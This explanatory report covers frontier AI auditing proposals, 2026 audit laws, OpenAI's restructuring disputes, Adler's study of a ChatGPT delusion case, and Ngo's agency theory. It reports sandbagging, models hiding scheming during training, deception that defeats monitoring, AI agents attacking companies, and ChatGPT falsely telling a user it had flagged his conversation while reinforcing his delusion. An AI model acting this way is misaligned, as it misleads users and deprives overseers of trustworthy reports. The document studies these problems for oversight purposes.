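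AVERI, a non-profit, refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of models from several of them, including OpenAI. Refusing cash protects it from the most direct kind of pressure, but some of its funders would benefit from more auditing. One funder, the AI Underwriting Company, has proposed a standard that would let insurers offer better terms to businesses using audited models. Another, the non-profit Fathom, campaigns for government-licensed verification organisations.

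### What an auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out AVERI's proposal. Its 48 authors include METR's president, Chris Painter, and Steven Adler, who left OpenAI shortly after Brundage. The proposal covers developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

Auditors would check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its practices comply with the law, industry standards and its own policies. They would look at deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks, unintended AI behavior, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harm from interacting with AI, such as emotional dependence.

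The proposal's most distinctive feature is that auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one model can still miss the danger. A company might protect its public chatbot well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards. The riskiest model might also be one that only employees use. Auditors would also examine the company's computing hardware, what it runs on that hardware, and how it makes decisions about safety.

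This requires, at a minimum, that auditors can query the model as often as they like. For stronger conclusions they also need to look inside it, modify it, read internal risk assessments and incident reports, and interview staff. To protect the company's secrets, they could work in its offices or on its laptops.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it.

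| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to bring out | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to model internals, internal documents, staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
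| AAL-3 | Years; full access to every model and any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The dates for the top two levels are uncertain and assume large investments soon. AAL-4 is meant to be good enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project's Plan A would need. At every level, the auditors' conclusion should lapse once the company changes something the conclusion depends on.

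### Who pays the auditor

AI evaluators currently get their money from both philanthropy and AI companies. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, an auditor may expect more work, or continued access, after a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry. They don't choose between these, but wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. They insist that someone other than the audited company pays, but only for audits at AAL-3 or above. Brundage later suggested pooling the industry's money, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

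The paper's other safeguards mostly come from financial auditing. The lead auditor may not directly own shares in the company, audit firms must keep consulting separate from auditing, and people who move between the two sides must wait before working on an audit. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board created after the Enron accounting scandal, would inspect audit firms' work and could take away their accreditation.

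Financial auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. This limit is hard to apply to AI auditing because a firm that earns equal fees from each client needs at least seven clients to keep each one below 15%, and there are not many frontier AI companies. The paper suggests the limit may have to be higher for AI.

### Checking that a dangerous capability is absent

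Suppose a company claims that its new model cannot reliably help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. Under the framework, an auditor would need to do roughly the following:

1. Agree on what the claim means, then record the tests and the pass mark before seeing any results.
2. Test a version of the model without its safeguards. A model that refuses to help with an attack may still know how to carry one out, and users sometimes get around refusals.
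3. Try hard to make the model succeed, using experts, suitable tools and perhaps extra training. If the auditor makes only a feeble attempt, the model's failure means little.
4. Look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. This may require access to the model's internals. The auditor also has to keep the questions private, so that the company cannot train the model on them.
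5. Confirm that the model in the test is the one the company actually deploys, for instance by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' output.
6. Check computing records for other models that might have the capability.

At AAL-1, auditors can switch off the filters around a model but cannot remove every safeguard. The paper's example of a conclusion at this level is that, after three weeks of testing, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". At AAL-2, auditors can also remove all safeguards, search for sandbagging and compare the model they tested with the deployed one. Auditors could expect to notice a large training run that the company had hidden only at AAL-3.

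Even a perfect test can only put a limit on the risk. If a model has a 1% chance of success at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails 300 times in a row is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

An auditor who sees 300 attempts all fail can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. But an attacker with a 1% success rate who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test is reassuring only if it involves far more attempts than a determined attacker would make.

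### A trial with Google

In an August 2026 trial, AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Evaluators usually reveal their questions to a model's owner because AI companies almost never hand over their weights, so the questions have to be sent to the company's servers.

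The encrypted questions and weights went into a secure enclave, a computing environment that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. Both sides had approved the code in advance, and only AVERI could decrypt the results. Encryption added little to the computing cost. The main expense was the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

The trial still required trust in Google, because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services verified that the enclave was running the intended software. The model also fitted on a single chip, unlike the largest models. AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method can work but not how safe the model is.

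### The audit rules of 2026

Governments and companies took up outside auditing quickly during the year, in different forms.

| Measure | Who it covers | What it does | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI's framework | Frontier AI developers | Audits safety claims and practices across the company | Proposal |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million a year | Requires annual audits of compliance with the law | Law; audits start in 2028 |
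| California's two laws | Auditors | Set standards for verification organisations and create a register of evaluators | Signed in September 2026 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Promises an outside auditor or evaluator of safety practices | Voluntary |

Illinois's SB 315 was the first American law to require such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. Like AVERI's framework, the law extends audits beyond individual models, requiring the auditor to assess the company's internal controls.

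But an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company obeys the Act, which requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it (DLA Piper, 2026). A company with an undemanding framework could presumably pass. Brundage and colleagues had already pointed out that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards, which limits how strict an audit based on those laws can be.

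California started with auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced companies and whether to define what counts as an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

The September White House accord has the broadest support in the industry. NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, but no regulation backs it up.

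All of these rely on outsiders who are supposed to be independent, but that is weak evidence of AVERI's influence. AVERI's endorsement of the Illinois bill shows only that it wanted the bill to pass. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already called for independent evaluators, and California legislators were writing testing requirements into bills before AVERI launched. The accord followed a summer in which AI agents attacked real companies, which is a more obvious reason for companies to promise audits than a think tank's paper.

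Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what AVERI wants. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk evaluators have, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories set in advance, and METR may say whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need its permission to publish.

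### The case against relying on auditors

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to another, so strict agencies lost business, while the penalties for being lax were years away. The government had certified these agencies, but that made little difference.

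Scholl criticizes Fathom's plan, in which companies that choose to be certified get some protection from lawsuits. AVERI's proposal is more careful. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad legal protection in return for shallow audits would make things worse, and they cite the "rubber stamping" of financial audits before the 2008 crisis. But they have not settled who should pay for audits, and Scholl's argument applies to any system in which companies choose their auditors. Scholl also notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few exist. A regulator with only a few AI auditors might be just as reluctant to punish one.

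Refusing AI companies' money solves only part of the problem. METR takes none, but Mother Jones reported that Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of METR's November report on the company during the project. The researcher declined, and METR's policy now requires recusal in such cases. METR still needs Anthropic's permission for access, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in that report.

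The tests are immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results meaningful outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and co-author of AVERI's paper, said that evaluations become less accurate as their scope widens from a model to a system and then to several agents. "It's a mess," she said. This is a problem for AVERI, which wants auditors to take a wide view of a company, including the things they are worst at measuring. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants outsiders to inspect earlier versions of a model too, because it might show signs of scheming partway through training and hide them by the end.

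Cost is a weaker objection, at least to the Illinois law. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $600,000 audit would cost 0.12% of revenue, and even $5 million a year would be 1%. Audits could burden smaller companies more if lawmakers lowered the threshold. The shortage of specialists is a more serious objection. AVERI's paper estimates that only a few hundred work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI.

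An audit also does nothing if the company ignores it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). In a co-written paper, she also warned that audit rules could shut out competitors, and that the industry may miss harm to civil rights by focusing on catastrophes. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal proposal to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. Whether that makes the companies safer depends largely on what they must do when an evaluator finds a fault.

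### AI welfare and law-following AI

At OpenAI, Rosie Campbell worked on the possibility of digital sentience. She continued this work at Eleos AI, a research group on AI welfare. The group mainly studies whether an AI could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and how people should treat it if so. A chatbot's statements about whether it has feelings are poor evidence, because it has learned from human writing and can describe feelings convincingly whether or not it has any. Its developers can also train it to claim or deny them.

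Cullen O'Keefe, another former OpenAI employee and a co-author of AVERI's paper, works at the Institute for Law and AI on law-following AI, the idea that developers should build AI agents to refuse instructions if following them would break the law. An agent that does exactly what its user wants can still help the user commit fraud. Requiring it to follow the law would give it a public standard that neither the user nor the developer had written. But laws conflict and their meaning is often disputed, so the agent would sometimes need the judgement of a good lawyer.

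### Paul Christiano's return to OpenAI

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. METR's *Paul Christiano* records that he then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations project became METR. He later worked on AI testing for the US government.

In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there. His formal power comes from the Foundation, where he also sits on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He kept his government post, where he recuses himself from model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

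His career also shows how hard it is to stay independent in such a small field. He is married to Ajeya Cotra, Mother Jones noted, and she co-wrote METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR published it two weeks before news of his appointment, but any later METR audit of OpenAI would have to address the marriage. He has not softened his warnings since joining the board. In November, speaking for himself, he said there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government.

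## Court briefs, open letters and published tests

The OpenAI Foundation, whose board Christiano joined in September 2026, nearly lost control of OpenAI. In December 2024 the company proposed to end the control that its founding non-profit had over its business. Twelve former employees opposed the plan in a brief that a federal court refused to accept. Ten signed a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could block the plan. The attorneys general let a revised version go ahead only after OpenAI had made 20 concessions.

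Steven Adler signed both documents. He has also published his own analysis of ChatGPT's behaviour, which did not require OpenAI's cooperation.

### What non-profit control meant

OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as an ordinary non-profit. By 2019 its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power, so they created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investors' money. Investors and employees signed agreements that placed the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, ahead of their financial returns.

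In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), the people who wrote to the attorneys general described several other safeguards:

- Directors had a legal duty to ensure that AGI benefited humanity, and the attorneys general could enforce it.
- Investors' profits had a ceiling, and anything above it went to the non-profit.
- If OpenAI built AGI, the non-profit would decide what to do with it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI.
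- In the Charter's "stop-and-assist" clause, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help.

Under the December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors have to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The non-profit would own shares in the PBC and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

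OpenAI's reasons were mainly commercial. It could offer investors and staff only capped profits, while its competitors could offer ordinary shares. Some investors had also reserved the right to take their money back with interest if OpenAI did not simplify its finances. These are good reasons to remove the caps, but the letter's signers pointed out that OpenAI had not explained why it also had to remove the non-profit's control.

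### The brief that the court refused

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the non-profit mission. On 11 April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to the case. In *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, Goldman (2025) named the twelve former employees behind the brief: Adler, Campbell, Kokotajlo, Markov, Ngo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright, Neil Chowdhury, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry and Jeffrey Wu.

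Their evidence was mostly about what OpenAI had told its staff. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, they said the company had used non-profit control to recruit people who worried about AI safety, and that some had turned down Google or Anthropic because of it. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) reported that they also described assurances Altman gave at an all-hands meeting in late 2020.

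They argued from this that the plan would break the Charter. Under the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI would have to give up a race when winning would be worth the most. A non-profit board could do that, but shareholders in control of the company would have strong reasons to speed up instead, and perhaps to cut corners on safety. The former employees therefore thought the promise would no longer be credible.

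Markov added his own three-page declaration. He wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the non-disparagement agreements and that the Charter had been "a smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. His claim that Altman lied is an inference from the signature on OpenAI's equity documents, which does not establish what Altman knew.

OpenAI did not answer the allegations about Altman. It told Goldman that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that it was adopting the same structure as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The comparison is fair but incomplete, because Anthropic had never promised its donors and staff that a non-profit would control it. Markov did work for a competitor, which could have biased him, but he also told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

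Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief on 1 May in a footnote to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), writing that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues. At that stage she had to decide whether Musk's allegations, if true, would amount to valid legal claims, so new facts from former employees could not help, even if they were accurate.

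A commenter on the forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI* thought the ruling was plainly right. The commenter argued that Musk could ask the employees to give evidence if he wanted these facts before the court, and that an amicus brief should not be a way around the rules for giving evidence. According to the post, the court had accepted an earlier brief from the advocacy group Encode. That brief arrived while the judge was deciding whether to halt the restructuring temporarily, when the arguments for and against it were more relevant.

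The former employees' evidence also fitted Musk's case poorly. He had to show what OpenAI's founders promised him, mostly in emails from 2015 to 2019. But the twelve, who had worked there between 2018 and 2024, described what the company told its staff. The judge dismissed Musk's false advertising claim in the same order, partly because he had helped write the public statement he said had misled him. She let other claims continue, including fraud and implied contract claims.

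### The letter to the attorneys general

Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so the former employees' arguments were much more relevant to them than to Musk's lawsuit. The letter to California's Rob Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings is dated 17 April 2025, six days after the brief. Its main author was Page Hedley, a lawyer who was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. He told the Associated Press that he was ultimately worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created".

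Nine other former employees signed, including Adler, Krueger and Sastry. Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, and Kokotajlo are the only two who signed this letter, the court brief and the 2024 "right to warn" letter. The letter's other signatories include Lessig, Geoffrey Hinton and the Nobel Prize-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

The legal argument has three steps:

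1. Under Delaware law, the directors of a charity with a specific purpose must advance that purpose, and a decision that clearly threatens it is outside their powers.
2. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Controlling a leading AI company does more for this purpose than money could.
3. The directors therefore could not sell control at any price, even to fund other good causes.

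The signers compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for something else. They also noticed that OpenAI had not put a price on control. The non-profit would exchange its financial interest for shares of similar value, and might get nothing for giving up control.

Their most persuasive point is probably about enforcement. Under the old structure, an attorney general could sue the board for neglecting the mission. The proposed structure would let only shareholders sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they would usually want more profit.

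OpenAI had argued that it needed a structure like its competitors' to keep up with them. The signers replied that keeping up helps the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI builds AGI first. They said the best reason to believe this was OpenAI's legal duty to humanity, which the plan would remove. They also listed OpenAI's failings to show that its record was not enough reason to believe it. Their claim that OpenAI "reneged" on its pledge of computing power to the Superalignment team is too strong, because the pledge had no settled schedule.

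The argument for non-profit control also depends on that control being effective. The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 lasted only days. The signers accepted that the safeguards had not stopped managers from trying to remove those safeguards, and asked for a board with its own staff, budget and information.

On 5 May, less than three weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. The timing is only weak evidence that the letter caused the reversal. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Jennings had begun her review by October 2024, months before the former employees wrote, though they may have strengthened her position.

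OpenAI was less conciliatory towards other critics. In a letter to Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI (2025) answered a petition accusing it of breaching a charitable trust and violating its tax-exempt status. Its lawyers called these positions baseless in fact and law, and said they "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". Some competitors would certainly gain, but that doesn't affect whether the legal argument is correct.

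### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The following comparison comes from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which Hedley wrote with three colleagues from advocacy groups.

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
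| Non-profit's control of the business | Full | None | Approves safety and security decisions; appoints the company's directors |
| Who governs AGI? | The non-profit | Not the non-profit | Not the non-profit, apart from the powers above |
| Stop-and-assist promise | In the Charter | Not mentioned | Kept, because the company had to adopt the Charter |
| Non-profit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Perhaps 9–19% | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |

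Under the most important concession, the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general meet the company's senior executives every quarter and can take action if the non-profit's directors neglect these duties.

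Hedley and his colleagues called this a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to the mission. They worried, among other things, that almost the same people sat on both boards. A director who thinks mainly about the company is unlikely to supervise it strictly. The attorneys general required a second non-profit director from outside the company's board within a year. Christiano qualifies because he is only an observer on that board, and he has the safety expertise that Hedley's group had asked for.

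Shareholders can also remove directors with a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This power could seriously threaten non-profit control, but it would be hard to use at present. If votes follow shares and the non-profit keeps its 26%, the owners of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to agree. Removing directors becomes easier if new share issues dilute the non-profit's stake.

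The warrant may be a bigger problem. It gives the non-profit extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From the 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a tenfold rise would value the company at roughly $5 trillion. The people who can halt a dangerous release therefore lead a non-profit that gains a great deal if the company grows quickly. Hedley's group feared this could bias the committee towards speed.

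Outsiders cannot fully judge the new arrangement because a document that defines the committee's powers is not public and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the warrant. The company also adopted the Charter as a set of principles but left its stop-and-assist promise out of the certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

### The verdict in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk's lawsuit continued after the restructuring. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss his claim that OpenAI had broken its promise to operate as a charitable trust. OpenAI called the suit "baseless" and part of a "pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

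OpenAI had already said in an April 2025 counterclaim, which The Hill quoted, that Musk resented the success of a company he had left and "declared doomed", and that he wanted the technological lead for himself, not for humanity. At the trial, its lawyers called the lawsuit a tactic to slow down a rival, The Next Web reported in *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Musk denied this, though he owns a competing AI company. Markov had tried to keep the former employees out of this quarrel, writing that their brief had "nothing to do with Elon Musk".

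The jury heard three weeks of testimony in Oakland and took about two hours to reach a decision on 18 May 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the nine jurors found Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

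Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. He sued in 2024, five years after OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary. Musk said he had not understood the full extent of the change until 2023, but the jury did not accept this. He called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

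The verdict is a clear win for OpenAI, but it does not resolve the former employees' complaint, because the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Any limits on the company now come from its agreements with the attorneys general, which do not depend on Musk's case.

### Adler and the million-word conversation

Since leaving OpenAI, Adler has studied what anyone outside the company can examine, such as its public documents and the behaviour of its products. His best-known analysis, from October 2025, is about Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness.

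ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. Fortune (2025) reported that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. His paranoia lasted about three weeks and ended when he consulted another chatbot, Google's Gemini. If most of the conversation took place in those weeks, he talked to ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day.

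Brooks gave Adler permission to use the transcripts, according to Futurism. Adler read them for statements he could check. He found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*). This is worse than an ordinary factual error because it gave Brooks reason to think that people at OpenAI knew about his situation.

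Adler also tried to measure how ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had jointly built public classifiers, automated tools that label messages by how a chatbot responds to a user's feelings. Adler later ran them on the conversation and found that ChatGPT's replies had reinforced Brooks's beliefs. This account of the classifiers comes from *ChatGPT Delusions*, an unsigned All Global News article, so it deserves some caution.

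Because the test used OpenAI's own tools, the company could hardly complain that a hostile critic had designed it. If the result is right, it suggests that OpenAI already had a way to detect such conversations. Adler recommended that OpenAI use tools of this kind, make its chatbots answer honestly about what they can do, and employ enough people to help users in distress. OpenAI had called the work with MIT a valuable first step but had not committed to putting the classifiers into its products.

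The study covers only Brooks, whom Adler chose because his conversation had gone badly wrong, so it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. It also does not compare his conversation with long ones that ended well. If the classifiers flag many of those too, they would be much less useful for detecting harmful ones. The transcripts show that ChatGPT fed the delusion, but not whether Brooks would have developed one without ChatGPT.

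Research at Stanford makes it less likely that the case was isolated. In Stanford HAI's *AI's delusional spirals and what to do about them*, the researcher Jared Moore said such spirals occur because chatbots generally tend to defer to users and prolong conversations, and have no way to slow down a dangerous one. He and his colleagues also suggested that developers test how readily a model encourages delusions.

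Only OpenAI can see how many of its users have conversations like this one. AVERI's auditing proposal, which Adler co-wrote, would have outside auditors examine this kind of harm. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could run the classifiers on a random sample of long conversations to find out how many resemble this one, which Adler's study does not show.

### What a statement, a letter and a test can prove

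A sworn statement is most useful for private events, such as what Altman told a staff meeting. The witness risks prosecution for lying, and in a trial the other side can ask questions. Someone whose declaration is attached to an amicus brief faces the same risk of prosecution but isn't questioned. A witness's opinion about Altman's motives is still an opinion, even if it is given under oath and the other side can question it.

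An open letter works well when the important facts are already public. It cannot prove much about private events, even if a Nobel laureate signs it. Hedley and his co-signers based their main argument on OpenAI's articles of incorporation, its Charter and Altman's testimony to Congress, all of which Bonta and Jennings could look up. They also wrote to officials who could act on the argument, whereas the twelve former employees addressed theirs to a judge deciding a narrower question.

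A test like Adler's requires the least trust from readers, because anyone with the transcript and the classifiers can repeat the analysis. It would be just as sound if he had never worked at OpenAI. But it can only show what ChatGPT did. Learning what OpenAI's managers knew about such conversations, and when, would still require a witness or the company's internal records.

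## Richard Ngo's theory of agents made of smaller agents

Richard Ngo was one of the twelve former employees behind the brief in Musk's lawsuit. He describes a theory of intelligent agency as his most fundamental project since leaving OpenAI. An agent here is anything that forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to get what it wants. Ngo thinks agents are made of smaller agents, which he calls subagents. For example, a company consists of people, and a person has conflicting drives, such as wanting to finish a report and wanting to go to bed.

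Ngo most wants to understand how subagents combine into robust larger agents and how those larger agents change their subagents' values, according to his profile at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. This could matter for alignment because an AI may also have conflicting goals, and its behaviour would depend on how it resolves them.

Ngo wants the theory to be "scale-free", meaning that the same principles describe a part of a mind, a person, a company and a country. He wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* in 2026 that he believes agency works this way, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment. The general idea dates back at least to 1986, when Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple agents.

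Nobody has yet turned the idea into satisfactory mathematics. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit asked for a formalism in which the objects at every level are of the same type. A formalism in which agents vote to produce a contract fails this test, because a contract is not an agent and cannot join a larger group. Kulveit also wanted the formalism to represent intentions and to be rich enough for real situations. He knew of no such formalism.

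### Expected utility maximisation

Ngo starts from two existing theories of a single agent. In the more familiar one, an agent has beliefs in the form of probabilities and goals in the form of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. It chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum covers every possible outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action a. If an action has a 70% chance of an outcome worth 10 and otherwise leads to one worth nothing, its expected utility is 7, so the agent prefers it to an action that is certain to lead to an outcome worth 6.

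Ngo thinks this works well for one-off choices from a fixed list, but much less well for agents that learn as they go. In the theory, beliefs and goals are completely separate, but real agents build both from the same concepts, so a change in the concepts changes both. His example, in the earlier post *Coalitional agency*, is a medieval believer who wants above all to get their soul into heaven but then concludes that souls do not exist. A fixed utility function would still rank outcomes by what happens to the soul, and would not help the former believer work out what to want instead.

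He also points out that agents often act on habits learned by trial and error, long before they know why the habits work. Such an agent does not choose actions by consulting its beliefs and goals. Ngo doubts that the theory of deep learning or reinforcement learning can fill these gaps, because he thinks both fields are too broad to support many general claims.

### Active inference

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that describes how an agent builds its beliefs and goals. It extends predictive coding, which models the brain as a hierarchy where each level predicts the activity of the level below. The lowest levels represent something like points of light, higher ones represent lines and shapes, and the highest represent abstract ideas such as "animal". Someone who is told that a pattern of blotches contains a dog may suddenly see the dog, because the higher-level prediction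 changes how the lower levels interpret the blotches.

When an observation doesn't match an agent's prediction, the agent can change the prediction or act to make it come true. A person who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise that expectation or light a fire. Ngo describes goals as beliefs so rigid that the agent finds it easier to change the world than to give them up. Unlike expected utility maximisation, this account describes beliefs and goals in the same terms.

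The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, which one can write as

G(a) = −Σ Q(o | a) × ln P(o) − I(a)

Here Q(o | a) is how likely the agent thinks outcome o is if it takes action a. P(o) is the probability its goals assign to the outcome, so it acts as a preference. I(a) is how much the agent expects to learn.

Suppose the cold person's goals give warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. Lighting a fire makes warmth 80% likely, and waiting makes it 30% likely. If neither action teaches the person anything, G is about 0.54 for the fire and 1.64 for waiting, so they light the fire.

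Without the learning term, the action with the lowest G is the one with the highest average ln P(o). This is the expected utility formula with ln P(o) as the utility, so Ngo regards expected utility maximisation as a special case of active inference. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) also treats expected utility theory as part of active inference. It claims that the learning term gives agents a reason to explore, which designers of reinforcement learning systems otherwise have to add by hand.

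Ngo objects that active inference doesn't explain how goals compete inside one agent. Economists can describe two utility maximisers bargaining or playing a game, but Ngo says that, as far as he knows, nobody can yet describe two goals doing this within a single active inference agent. He admits that his knowledge of the theory is incomplete. He thinks this gap matters because the biggest obstacle to one goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn will learn to win or avoid such conflicts. A theory in which an agent's parts cooperate perfectly and only whole agents compete also treats one level as special, which a scale-free theory must not do.

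### Harsanyi's theorem

If several utility maximisers merge into one agent, there is a standard answer to what the merged agent wants. The economist John Harsanyi proved it in 1955. He assumed that each member maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that they agree on the probabilities. He also assumed that the group respects unanimity, so if every member prefers one option to another, or is indifferent between them, the group is as well. Then, apart from a constant that affects no decision, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members':

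U(group) = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. It also says nothing about how the members would reach an agreement or why they would keep it.

Ngo thinks the weighted sum is far too rigid. He imagines Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If the merged agent gives one person's utility more weight, that person gets all the cake. With equal weights, the agent doesn't care how the cake is divided, so the smallest bribe could persuade it to give everything to one of them. Alice and Bob might want the merged agent to value fairness, but no choice of weights will make it do so.

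### Bargaining over two options

A standard example from bargaining theory, not Ngo's own, illustrates the problem. Two subagents must choose between X, worth 10 to the first and nothing to the second, and Y, worth nothing to the first and 4 to the second. If they cannot agree, both get nothing.

| Option | First subagent | Second subagent | Sum | Sum if the second scale is tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
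| X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Even lottery between X and Y | 5 | 2 | 7 | 11 |

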